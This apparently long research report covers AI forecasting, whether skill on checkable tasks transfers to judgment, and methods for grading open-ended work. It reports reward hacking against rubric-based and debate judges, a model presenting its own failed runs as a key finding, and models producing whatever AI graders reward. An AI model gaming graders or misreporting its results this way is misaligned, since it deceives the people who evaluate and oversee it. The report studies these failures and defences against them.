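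Skill at forecasting *Freeciv* games might not carry over to epidemics. But the institute can ask ordinary and conditional questions about the same games and measure how much accuracy a system loses on causal ones. Alexander sees no obvious reason why that loss should differ in the real world. One possible reason is that the game has fixed rules, which a model may have read about, whereas officials often do not know which factors matter. A poor result in *Freeciv* would therefore be more informative than a good one, since a system that confuses cause and correlation in a simple game is unlikely to do better on real policy questions.

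This work suits a small funder better than building another forecasting bot. Companies can already sell causal forecasts without proving they work, and at least one does something similar to what Alexander's sources suggest. Buyers could use a public test to see which systems deserve trust, and the test would remain useful when new models appeared.

Long-range forecasts are harder to improve. The three answers about the common cold were close, but the forecasters may have agreed because they read the same sources and reasoned in the same way. Alexander did not accept the systems' answers on a question that mattered to him, about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave the treaty a 1 per cent chance and Preseen 2.2 per cent. Alexander, whose allies are working towards such a treaty, decided that the question was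 too unusual for the systems to answer well. He may be right, but a good record on questions that resolve within months cannot show whether he is, and anyone can use the same excuse to ignore an unwelcome forecast.

Questions about AI progress often resolve quickly, and people who fund AI safety would probably act on the answers. Yet Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. A single miss like this is weak evidence of bias, since events given a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty. A long run of misses in the same direction is much harder to explain by luck, though some experts Alexander spoke to doubt that there is a problem. A funder could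 test for bias with a few hundred questions about AI that resolve within a year, written in advance so that nobody can later select only the ones forecasters got wrong.

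## Whether gains on verifiable tasks carry over to judgment and synthesis

Much of the progress in AI forecasting came from general models that companies were improving for other reasons. Judgment might improve in the same way, through what researchers call transfer, where training on one kind of task makes a model better at another. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy writes that a skill nobody can check has to come from generalisation, which developers can only hope for, or from weaker methods such as imitation.

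The value of a grant for the health officials' tool depends heavily on how strongly gains on verifiable tasks transfer to judgment and synthesis, because the tool is worth much less if a general-purpose model can soon do the same job. If transfer is strong, companies will produce such a model by training on code and mathematics, whether or not they care about outbreaks. If transfer is weak, the officials could wait years for one.

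### Research that runs as code

Coding-adjacent research consists of experiments that run as code and return a number. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a typical example. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model extra training. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, but a developer could easily train a model on thousands of similar tasks, because scoring them only requires timing the code.

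METR had already chosen the task and the metric to improve. In most research, people must also choose a question worth asking and interpret the results, and conceptual work may involve no experiments. The officials' tool depends mainly on these other skills.

Outside computing, even the experiments are hard to score. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where software can score huge numbers of candidate solutions at almost no cost. This has improved results on problems that had been open for decades. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and often gives only part of the answer.

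### How strong AI is where answers can be checked

AI now matches or beats leading experts on many checkable tasks. The launch announcement for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reports a score of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. AI has also solved one of the Millennium Problems. In software, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. Greenblatt had already found that AI could often complete massive programming tasks when the results were easy to verify.

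METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to complete it. In its original data, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

Progress is uneven even among checkable skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. The difference is small, but it is a first hint that leading in one field does not guarantee leading in another.

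### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Epoch AI has tried handing its staff's work to AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

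Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output length so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Checking only that the code ran and returned numbers would not have caught the mistake.

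Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models and again graded the work by hand. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to doubt their reliability as judges.

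Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. If skill on benchmarks carried over fully to this kind of work, the gap should have been much smaller. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will score highly. His evidence is mostly users' impressions, but if he is right, some training against checks may make judgment worse, because the model learns to satisfy the grader.

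According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has found a similar gap, with its models doing worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original collection. But the employees' tasks were also harder, so the gap does not come only from how easy the tasks are to verify.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

Software allows a more direct comparison, because both an automatic test and an expert can judge the same piece of work. METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, from three open-source projects review 296 changes written by AI. Most of these changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

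Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 per cent of these, and METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a rate of 34 per cent would become an adjusted score of 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Averaged over five models, the approval score was 24 percentage points below the test score.

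Some rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on AI, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise the change after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the exact numbers are out of date.

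It is unclear whether the gap was growing. Approval scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counts only models that were the best available at release.

### Designing experiments and choosing questions

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but it does not test the choice of problem. The model designs a series of experiments on one of eight AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent runs them. The same agent is used for every model so that a model's own coding ability doesn't affect its score.

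A model is more efficient if its experiments use less computing to match the best attempt by any of 24 human experts, each of whom tried at least one task. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. Leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results has kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Efficiency can rise faster than quality when the last improvements on a task require a lot of computing, because a slightly better design then saves many hours.

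Mowshowitz suspects that TasteVal measures experimental design more than taste, and says the writer Gwern has found serious problems with it. The tasks are also close to coding, so companies could train on similar ones. The result is good evidence that AI can learn to judge which experiment to run in AI research, but it is little evidence of whether that skill extends to work in a ministry or a hospital.

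Models do worse in biology. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that a laboratory had when it made each of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent chose the next step and was graded on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria that compared its choice with the laboratory's. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to use it. The scores may understate their ability, since the laboratory's choice was not necessarily the best, and the researchers had reworked any task that an AI solved too easily.

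Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, studied political science, which is further from code. They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared more than 260 proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which were which. The graders judged separately how convincing each design was and how much the study would teach people about an important question.

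GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's 9 per cent of the time. Early models often just compared states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, though the two groups may differ in many other ways. Almost all the leading models released from January 2026 onwards beat Snyder on design, but most still lost on the choice of question. These newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which some outside event divides similar places into groups almost at random.

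This is the best sign that judgment is improving outside code, because no automatic test can check whether a study of elections is well designed. The result on research questions is harder to interpret. Hall and Myers found that the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better, and they wonder whether people value a research question partly because a person thought of it. If so, a model's question could have trouble winning even if it is good.

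Two other tests reduce this problem by comparing models with a group of researchers, with mixed success. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score AI safety proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers confidently preferred one. They estimate that another researcher would agree with that preference 77 per cent of the time, while Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing would do at least that well on 92 pairs about one time in 25, so the model is probably better than chance, but not by much.

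*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models picked broad directions similar to the scientists' but were far behind them on concrete approaches. However, this test rewards predicting what researchers will do, so a brilliant idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would score badly.

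*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Yet the newest models were graded "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Someone who heard only the first finding would miss this improvement, and the two findings are consistent only if a test can clear METR's bar without being useful.

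### More ideas than anyone can test

If AI speeds up producing ideas more than testing them, testing will become the bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

A growing backlog of untested hypotheses would not prove that AI has poor judgment, since a biologist with twice as many good ideas and the same laboratory would have one too. But an assistant with excellent judgment could help by picking the ten hypotheses out of a hundred most worth testing. LabBench suggests that current models are not yet reliable at making such choices.

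### How to test transfer directly

Comparing finished models cannot show which part of their training produced their judgment. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra differ in many ways besides how much code and mathematics their developers trained them on, and some companies also pay experts to write rubrics for open-ended work. Even with Olmo 3, whose training is fully documented, any improvement in advice could have come from the general conversation in its reinforcement learning data.

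A proper test of transfer would start with two copies of one model. Researchers would train the first only on mathematics and code with automatic checks, and give the second the same amount of extra training on ordinary text. Both copies would then assess conflicting evidence from 200 past outbreaks, and experts would choose the better assessment of each outbreak without knowing which copy wrote it.

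If training on checkable tasks did not improve judgment, each copy should win about half the comparisons. The copy trained on those tasks would then win 120 or more of the 200 comparisons by luck only about 0.3 per cent of the time. With 20 comparisons, it would win at least 60 per cent by luck about a quarter of the time. At $100 each, the 200 comparisons would cost $20,000, which a small funder could afford on top of training a small open model.

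The experts might simply prefer the more polished writing. To guard against this, researchers could include cases where most specialists agree on how to weigh the evidence, such as when ten small studies contradict one large trial, and record whether each copy weighs it that way. A small model's result might also not hold for a much larger one, so the experiment would be worth repeating at two or three model sizes.

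### Weak transfer or hidden progress

One explanation of the gap is that transfer is weak. Training on code and mathematics may mostly teach skills specific to those subjects, along with a tendency to produce whatever the check rewards. The other explanation is that transfer is real, but people miss it because they ask only whether the work is good enough to use. For example, the model that met more of the 14 requirements for reproducing the debate experiment showed progress, even though it still failed overall.

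Simple arithmetic shows how much a pass-or-fail judgment can hide. Suppose a piece of work has to meet 20 criteria, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model that improves from meeting 65 per cent of the criteria to meeting 82 per cent still fails almost every time. Going from 90 to 99 per cent is a smaller gain, but it turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. In practice, some criteria are much harder than others. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65 per cent may come mostly from the easy ones, in which case the average could rise for a while without any improvement in judgment.

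The two explanations predict different things:

| What to measure | If transfer is weak | If progress is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the judgment criteria alone | Stay nearly flat while coding scores rise | Rise with each new model |
| Time an expert needs to repair the work | Hardly falls | Falls long before the work is usable as it stands |
| Two models with equal benchmark scores | Can differ greatly in judgment | Have similar judgment |
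| Two copies in a transfer experiment | Win about equally often | The copy trained on checkable tasks wins |

Some of the evidence suggests that models are making progress that pass-or-fail measures miss. METR's grades for test design rose while the number of useful tests stayed at zero. Maintainers accepted hardly any more changes from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus's failures were only in code quality. Anthropic's leading model improved from 65 to 82 per cent between Epoch's October and November rounds, if the rounds are comparable, but still did not meet the full standard on any task.

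Over the same month, OpenAI's leading model stayed at 65 per cent. Weak transfer predicts both this and the 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores. AI systems' weaker results on conditional forecasts are also consistent with it. METR also tried a more lenient standard for code, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable. The gap between the results under this standard and those of the automatic tests was about as large as before. This counts against the idea that most of the rejected changes were near misses, although the lenient standard is still pass-or-fail.

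Models' judgment is clearly improving in some areas, especially experimental design, so the lack of usable work is a poor guide to how fast they are improving. But the improvement does not seem to follow automatically from skill at code and mathematics. Anthropic may have trained its models on judgment directly, in which case a funder can learn more from their progress about what companies are paying for than about transfer. Epoch could reduce this uncertainty with little effort by publishing separate scores on its judgment criteria for every model it has tested.

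## Ways to make hard-to-verify targets measurable

Epoch's staff graded judgment by hand, which works well for evaluating a model but is far too slow for training one. A funder could pay to make this grading cheap and reliable, and leave companies to build the tools. If that worked, the choice between verifiable and neglected projects would become easier, because the grant would fund work that few others are doing, and anyone could then measure progress on the officials' tool roughly as they measure progress on forecasting.

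Every method for making a hard-to-verify target measurable replaces the quality officials care about with something easier to observe. Much of the research since 2025 has tested how long the replacement still tracks that quality once a model is trained against it.

### Turning an expert's criteria into a reward

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an open-ended answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a strong language model read a good reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training then produced 16 answers, and a second model, the judge, decided which criteria each answer met. In the simplest version,

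reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

and training then favours the better answers in each group, as it did with the median programs. Here is how Gunjal and colleagues' weights would apply to two briefings from the officials' tool:

| Criterion | Weight | Briefing A | Briefing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the hospital figures and laboratory results conflict (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
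| Explains that the laboratory test may miss early infections (important) | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says when the next figures are due (optional) | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids presenting a guess as a fact (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 2.6 ÷ 2.9 = 0.90 | 2.2 ÷ 2.9 = 0.76 |

In the version that worked best, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating instead of adding up scores for each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. A model trained with AI-written rubrics scored 35.9 per cent, against 23.9 per cent for one whose judge rated answers without a rubric. Training with doctors' criteria did no better, at 34.8 per cent. But when the AI wrote its criteria without seeing a reference answer, the score fell to 32 per cent. Experts may therefore contribute more by writing good answers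 than by writing criteria. That is hard to do for outbreaks with conflicting evidence, where few agreed answers exist.

The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so some of the gain could come from learning to exploit its biases. Some of the gain was probably real, because scores also rose by up to 7 per cent on multiple-choice science questions, where a judge's biases hardly matter.

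### Goodhart's law, measured

Suppose a third briefing meets all four criteria by running to six pages, but includes two false statements about the virus that no criterion covers. It still gets a perfect reward. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once people or systems optimise for it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against one AI judge and had three stronger AI judges check the results. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, rewards rose steeply, but a growing share of the credit was undeserved. In the medical training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39 per cent early on to 65 per cent by the end. With a better training judge, that share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. GPT-4o-mini often accepted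 an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim.

Even the better judge could not make up for gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the stronger judges compare medical answers from before and after training with that judge. The stronger judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

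This probably happened because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something. An expert can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer might mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues show only a correlation between the two, and all their judges were AI systems, which may share blind spots. HealthBench would not have revealed the problem, since the model's score on it was still rising when training ended. About three-quarters of HealthBench's weight also rewards inclusion.

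Human graders have similar weaknesses. Wen and colleagues showed that training on human feedback can encourage answers that are convincing but factually flawed (cited in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*).

A model may train for a while before it learns to exploit a flaw in an AI judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in AI judges, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves. One model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Its score rose to 47.4 after training with an unaltered judge but fell to 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise. Models learned to exploit the planted bias in six of eight runs, after 68 to 478 training steps. A developer who stopped checking after 100 steps would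 have missed four of the six.

Developers have some defences against models gaming a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a second, stronger judge grade the model every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably gaming the rubric, because a training judge that was always too generous by the same amount would not produce that pattern. The method also hides a random part of the rubric at each step, so the model has no fixed list to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the rubric before training begins.

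Another defence is to keep changing the target. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) introduced a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the total weight, while a frozen copy of the original model compared pairs of answers. On short fiction, their model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. It beat its untrained version in 73.9 per cent of comparisons, against 57.5 per cent for a model trained on a fixed rubric. Human readers preferred its stories to those of the untrained model 70.5 per cent of the time. Readers' preferences in fiction are close to what the developer wants. Officials might prefer a briefing because it is fluent, so the same result for the officials' tool would be much less reassuring.

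### Scoring advice after the event

Advice usually depends on predictions, which a developer can score even when nobody can score the advice itself. Suppose a tool that advises officials recommends keeping schools open, partly because it estimates only a 15 per cent chance that intensive care wards will be full by 1 March. The developer records the probability, checks on 1 March whether the wards have filled, and calculates the Brier score. After a few hundred such predictions, a careful tool should score clearly better than a careless one.

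A tool that picks its own predictions can pick easy ones, so someone else has to choose the questions. A prediction can also change the outcome, for example when officials respond to a warning by opening more hospital wards. And a tool might forecast the number of patients perfectly but still give bad advice because it underestimates how much children lose when schools close.

When a forecast on a single question is scored only on its outcome, a lucky guess does as well as a sound one. *WorldReasoner* (2026) therefore scores a forecast's outcome, evidence and reasoning separately. It judges the reasoning against an account of the event's causes that software compiles afterwards. This helps only if the account is right, which can be hard to establish, since historians still disagree about the causes of events that ended a century ago.

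### Forecasting the past

Past-casting avoids the wait for outcomes by testing models on events that have already happened but that the models have not read about. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses a cutoff date of 1 July 2026, after the training data of all the models ended. An AI agent looked for events that were still undecided on that date and turned them into questions, such as whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6 per cent. Another agent checked that each question was clear and did not hint at the answer.

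The models could then search an archive of about 20 million news pages saved before July, as well as the live web. A separate AI reviewer checked each web page before a model saw it, and withheld pages that contained later information or whose timing was unclear. The reviewer saw neither the question nor the answer, so it could not favour evidence for the correct answer. It withheld 16 per cent of about 300,000 pages.

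The leading models scored 57 to 58 on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. On the 54 questions that also had a market price, they roughly matched the market. The researchers could also trace how models went wrong without waiting months for the outcomes. Some models trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, others followed a public consensus that turned out to be mistaken, and others applied correct evidence to the wrong case. The officials' tool would need to avoid these kinds of mistakes.

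Past-casting fails when information from after the forecast date leaks in. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested commercial search tools that claim to return only pages from before a given date. One tool's filter let through every undated result, and 61 per cent of the results were undated. Using these results, a Gemini model got a Brier score of 0.080, far better than any model or the market achieved with live evidence. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions and also found widespread leaks that inflated accuracy.

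*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the choice of question can also leak information about the outcome. A question dated December 2019 about a pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan would almost give away the answer, because few people would write it unless the outbreak had later become important. Wang, Wang and Deng acknowledge that the people and agents who wrote some of their questions could see the outcomes. *FinForesight* (2026) considers it unclear whether tests on past data, even with good screening, reliably predict live performance in finance.

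### Models that have read only old text

Testing a model's forecasts decades ahead against events that have already happened requires a model trained without information about those decades. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to ignore such information does not reliably work, so researchers have trained models from scratch on old text. One of the largest, Talkie, was trained on English books, newspapers, patents and other documents published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a smaller model that assigns lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913 than to descriptions of earlier ones. A modern model shows little difference, which suggests that the smaller model's cutoff worked.

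Such a model could forecast the 1930s from 1913. But Talkie is small, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and its training text of 260 billion tokens is also small by modern standards. Its mistakes might come from a lack of general ability, in which case they would reveal little about how well a better model could forecast 25 years ahead.

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggested that modern AI could write extra training text for such models, but warned that this text might leak information about later events. He also pointed out that researchers can tolerate labelling some real old documents as new, because the model only loses a little training text, whereas labelling a new document as old can expose the model to the answer.

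### Forecasting as a laboratory for arguments

Finnveden's more ambitious idea is for people to study forecasts they can score and learn from them how to judge arguments they can't check against outcomes. Developers have no outcomes to train on for forecasts more than a year ahead, so they will have to rely on people's opinions of a model's reasoning. Those opinions are useful only if people know which kinds of reasoning deserve trust.

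Researchers could use forecasts of events one to twelve months away to find reasoning strategies for longer forecasts. They would tell different AI systems to reason in different ways, such as by analogy or from how often similar events have happened. They would confirm that each system had followed its instructions, then compare the systems' forecasting scores. They would then teach the most successful strategies to systems that make longer forecasts.

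Finnveden wants lessons that people can understand, such as that analogies tend to mislead. If researchers found only that a certain 100,000-word prompt produced good forecasts for next spring, they would not know whether to trust its forecasts for 2040. He also proposes an experiment in which a team makes an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible to see whether the people it advises notice.

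The Forecasting Research Institute, with funding from Open Philanthropy, has carried out part of this plan using human arguments. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 55,463 forecasts from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, each with a written explanation. GPT-4o scored every explanation for 60 patterns, such as using statistics, oversimplifying or ignoring contrary evidence, for about $400 in total. The researchers then combined the scores into one measure of quality and compared it with the forecasts' accuracy.

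The correlation was 0.19 for single forecasts, where luck plays a large part, and 0.51 for forecasters over a whole season. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.) More than 90 per cent of the statistically significant patterns were in the direction the researchers had predicted. For example, extreme confidence and confirmation bias were associated with worse forecasts. The measure was better at finding weak forecasts than at finding the best ones. It also worked on newer forecasts that GPT-4o could not have seen in training, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.46.

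Human readers did worse on the tournament data. In a sample of 5,190 explanations, their ratings correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the AI measure. Readers gave much higher ratings to longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. But readers were at a disadvantage, because Karvetski and colleagues had fitted their measure to accuracy, and GPT-4o saw the forecast as well as the explanation, while readers saw only the explanation. On the newer forecasts, human ratings were about as good for judging single forecasts but still much worse for judging forecasters.

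The bigger uncertainty is whether the patterns cause accuracy. People who use statistics may forecast well because they are better informed or try harder, in which case teaching a model to use statistics might not help. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), an earlier experiment, gives some reason for doubt. It tested dozens of instructions, including to start with base rates, consider analogies or look for reasons a forecast might fail. Only two made a significant difference, and both made forecasts worse. One was to use Bayesian reasoning, which means starting with a probability and revising it as evidence comes in.

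Those models are now old, and an instruction is weaker than training. But training brings back Goodhart's law, because a model rewarded for the 60 patterns might learn to mention base rates in every answer without using them. Researchers could test for this by training a model on the patterns and seeing whether its forecasts improve along with its explanations. It would be harder to check whether the lessons still hold for forecasts decades ahead.

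### Two models argue before a judge

In debate, two models defend opposite answers and attack each other's mistakes, and then a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. The method is meant to help a judge who knows less than the models. Developers can use the judge's decision as a training reward. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

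Experiments on debate before 2025 gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that debate helped most when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. The benefit shrank when the judge could read it too, so debate may have worked partly by drawing out the relevant evidence. Drawing out evidence could still help health officials, who have no time to read 200 reports.

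Two newer studies used human judges to compare debate with advice from a single AI, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) used disputed claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) used little-known scientific and technical developments, and also tested AI judges. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after the debate or advice.

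| Judge and subject | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | 63 → 70 | 61 → 60 |
| People, unfamiliar science | 41 → 58 | 51 → 49 |
| GPT-5.2, unfamiliar science | 85 → 90 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unfamiliar science | 85 → 79 | |

Debate helped people in both studies, but they were still wrong 30 to 42 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but debate did not help most AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study nearly as much as it helped people. This is a problem for training, which needs far more decisions than people can make.

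The results for single advisers are a reason for caution about the officials' tool, which would normally give advice without an opponent. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, a judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges kept the right answer in only 49 per cent of them.

Elasky and colleagues studied when an AI judge benefits from a critic. They had weaker models judge whether a stronger model's solution to a coding or logic problem was correct. Adding a critic clearly improved the decisions in three of five pairs of models. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising mistakes, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often repeated the criticism without checking it. One round of criticism gave almost all the benefit. A developer could therefore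 run a small test of whether both conditions hold before setting up full debates.

Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a model on mathematics problems whose answers they knew but kept from the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent before falling. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7 per cent and kept accuracy near that level for much longer. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The stability probably matters more than the extra two points, since a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop training.

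The critic could also game the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit criticisms to at most 150 words, which may be too short for a careful objection to an outbreak briefing. Cooperation may suit some judges better than argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested this with one pair of models, which worked through their differences together. This beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average for the weakest judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones.

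All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers had to score the judges. Debate may work differently on political questions, such as what would follow from a treaty between the United States and China. Finnveden thinks experiments on how people judge such questions should begin soon, because researchers can test an AI on past events by controlling the information it gets, but they can't make a person forget what happened.

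### Checks that need no outcome

Some sets of answers can't all be right, whatever the truth is. Suppose a model gives a 70 per cent chance that most new cars sold in 2040 will be able to drive themselves and, when asked the reverse question, a 60 per cent chance that they won't. The two answers should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 130. At least one of them must be off by at least 15 points from the true chance, and the developer can know this without waiting until 2040.

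The same approach works for conditional forecasts. If a tool gives a 49 per cent chance that hospitals will fill up if schools close and 22 per cent if they stay open, its overall forecast for hospitals filling up must lie between those figures. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists consistency checks among the ways to evaluate forecasters without using outcomes. Finnveden would also check whether a model contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences, or becomes more evasive when an honest answer would embarrass its developer.

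A model can pass these consistency checks and still be useless. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself when a question is reversed, and training for consistency alone could produce a similar model. The checks are therefore much better at identifying bad tools than good ones.

Consistency is even less help with a definition of manipulation, since two rival definitions can both be coherent. A funder could instead pay for a collection of arguments graded by experts, much like Baig and colleagues' set of AI safety proposals, and score models on how closely their grades match the experts'. Keeping only the cases on which the experts are confident, as Baig and colleagues did, makes the scores more reliable but removes the contested cases, where people most need help.

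Planting flaws in the arguments would avoid some of the disagreement among experts. To test AI judges, Gunjal and colleagues made worse versions of medical answers that practitioners had approved, so they knew which answer in each pair was better. A philosopher could do the same to a sound argument by removing a premise or using a key word in two senses. Experts could agree that the altered version is worse without agreeing on the conclusion. But a model trained to find planted flaws might miss the subtler flaws that philosophers introduce by accident.

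The experts' grades need checking too. The tournament readers in Karvetski and colleagues' study had a checklist for good forecasting and had made forecasts on the same questions, yet their ratings were a poor guide to which forecasts were accurate. A funder could include 100 arguments about events in the next six months in a set of 300. If the experts' grades for those 100 were unrelated to what happened, the grades for the other 200 would deserve much less trust.

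### When a good benchmark attracts industry

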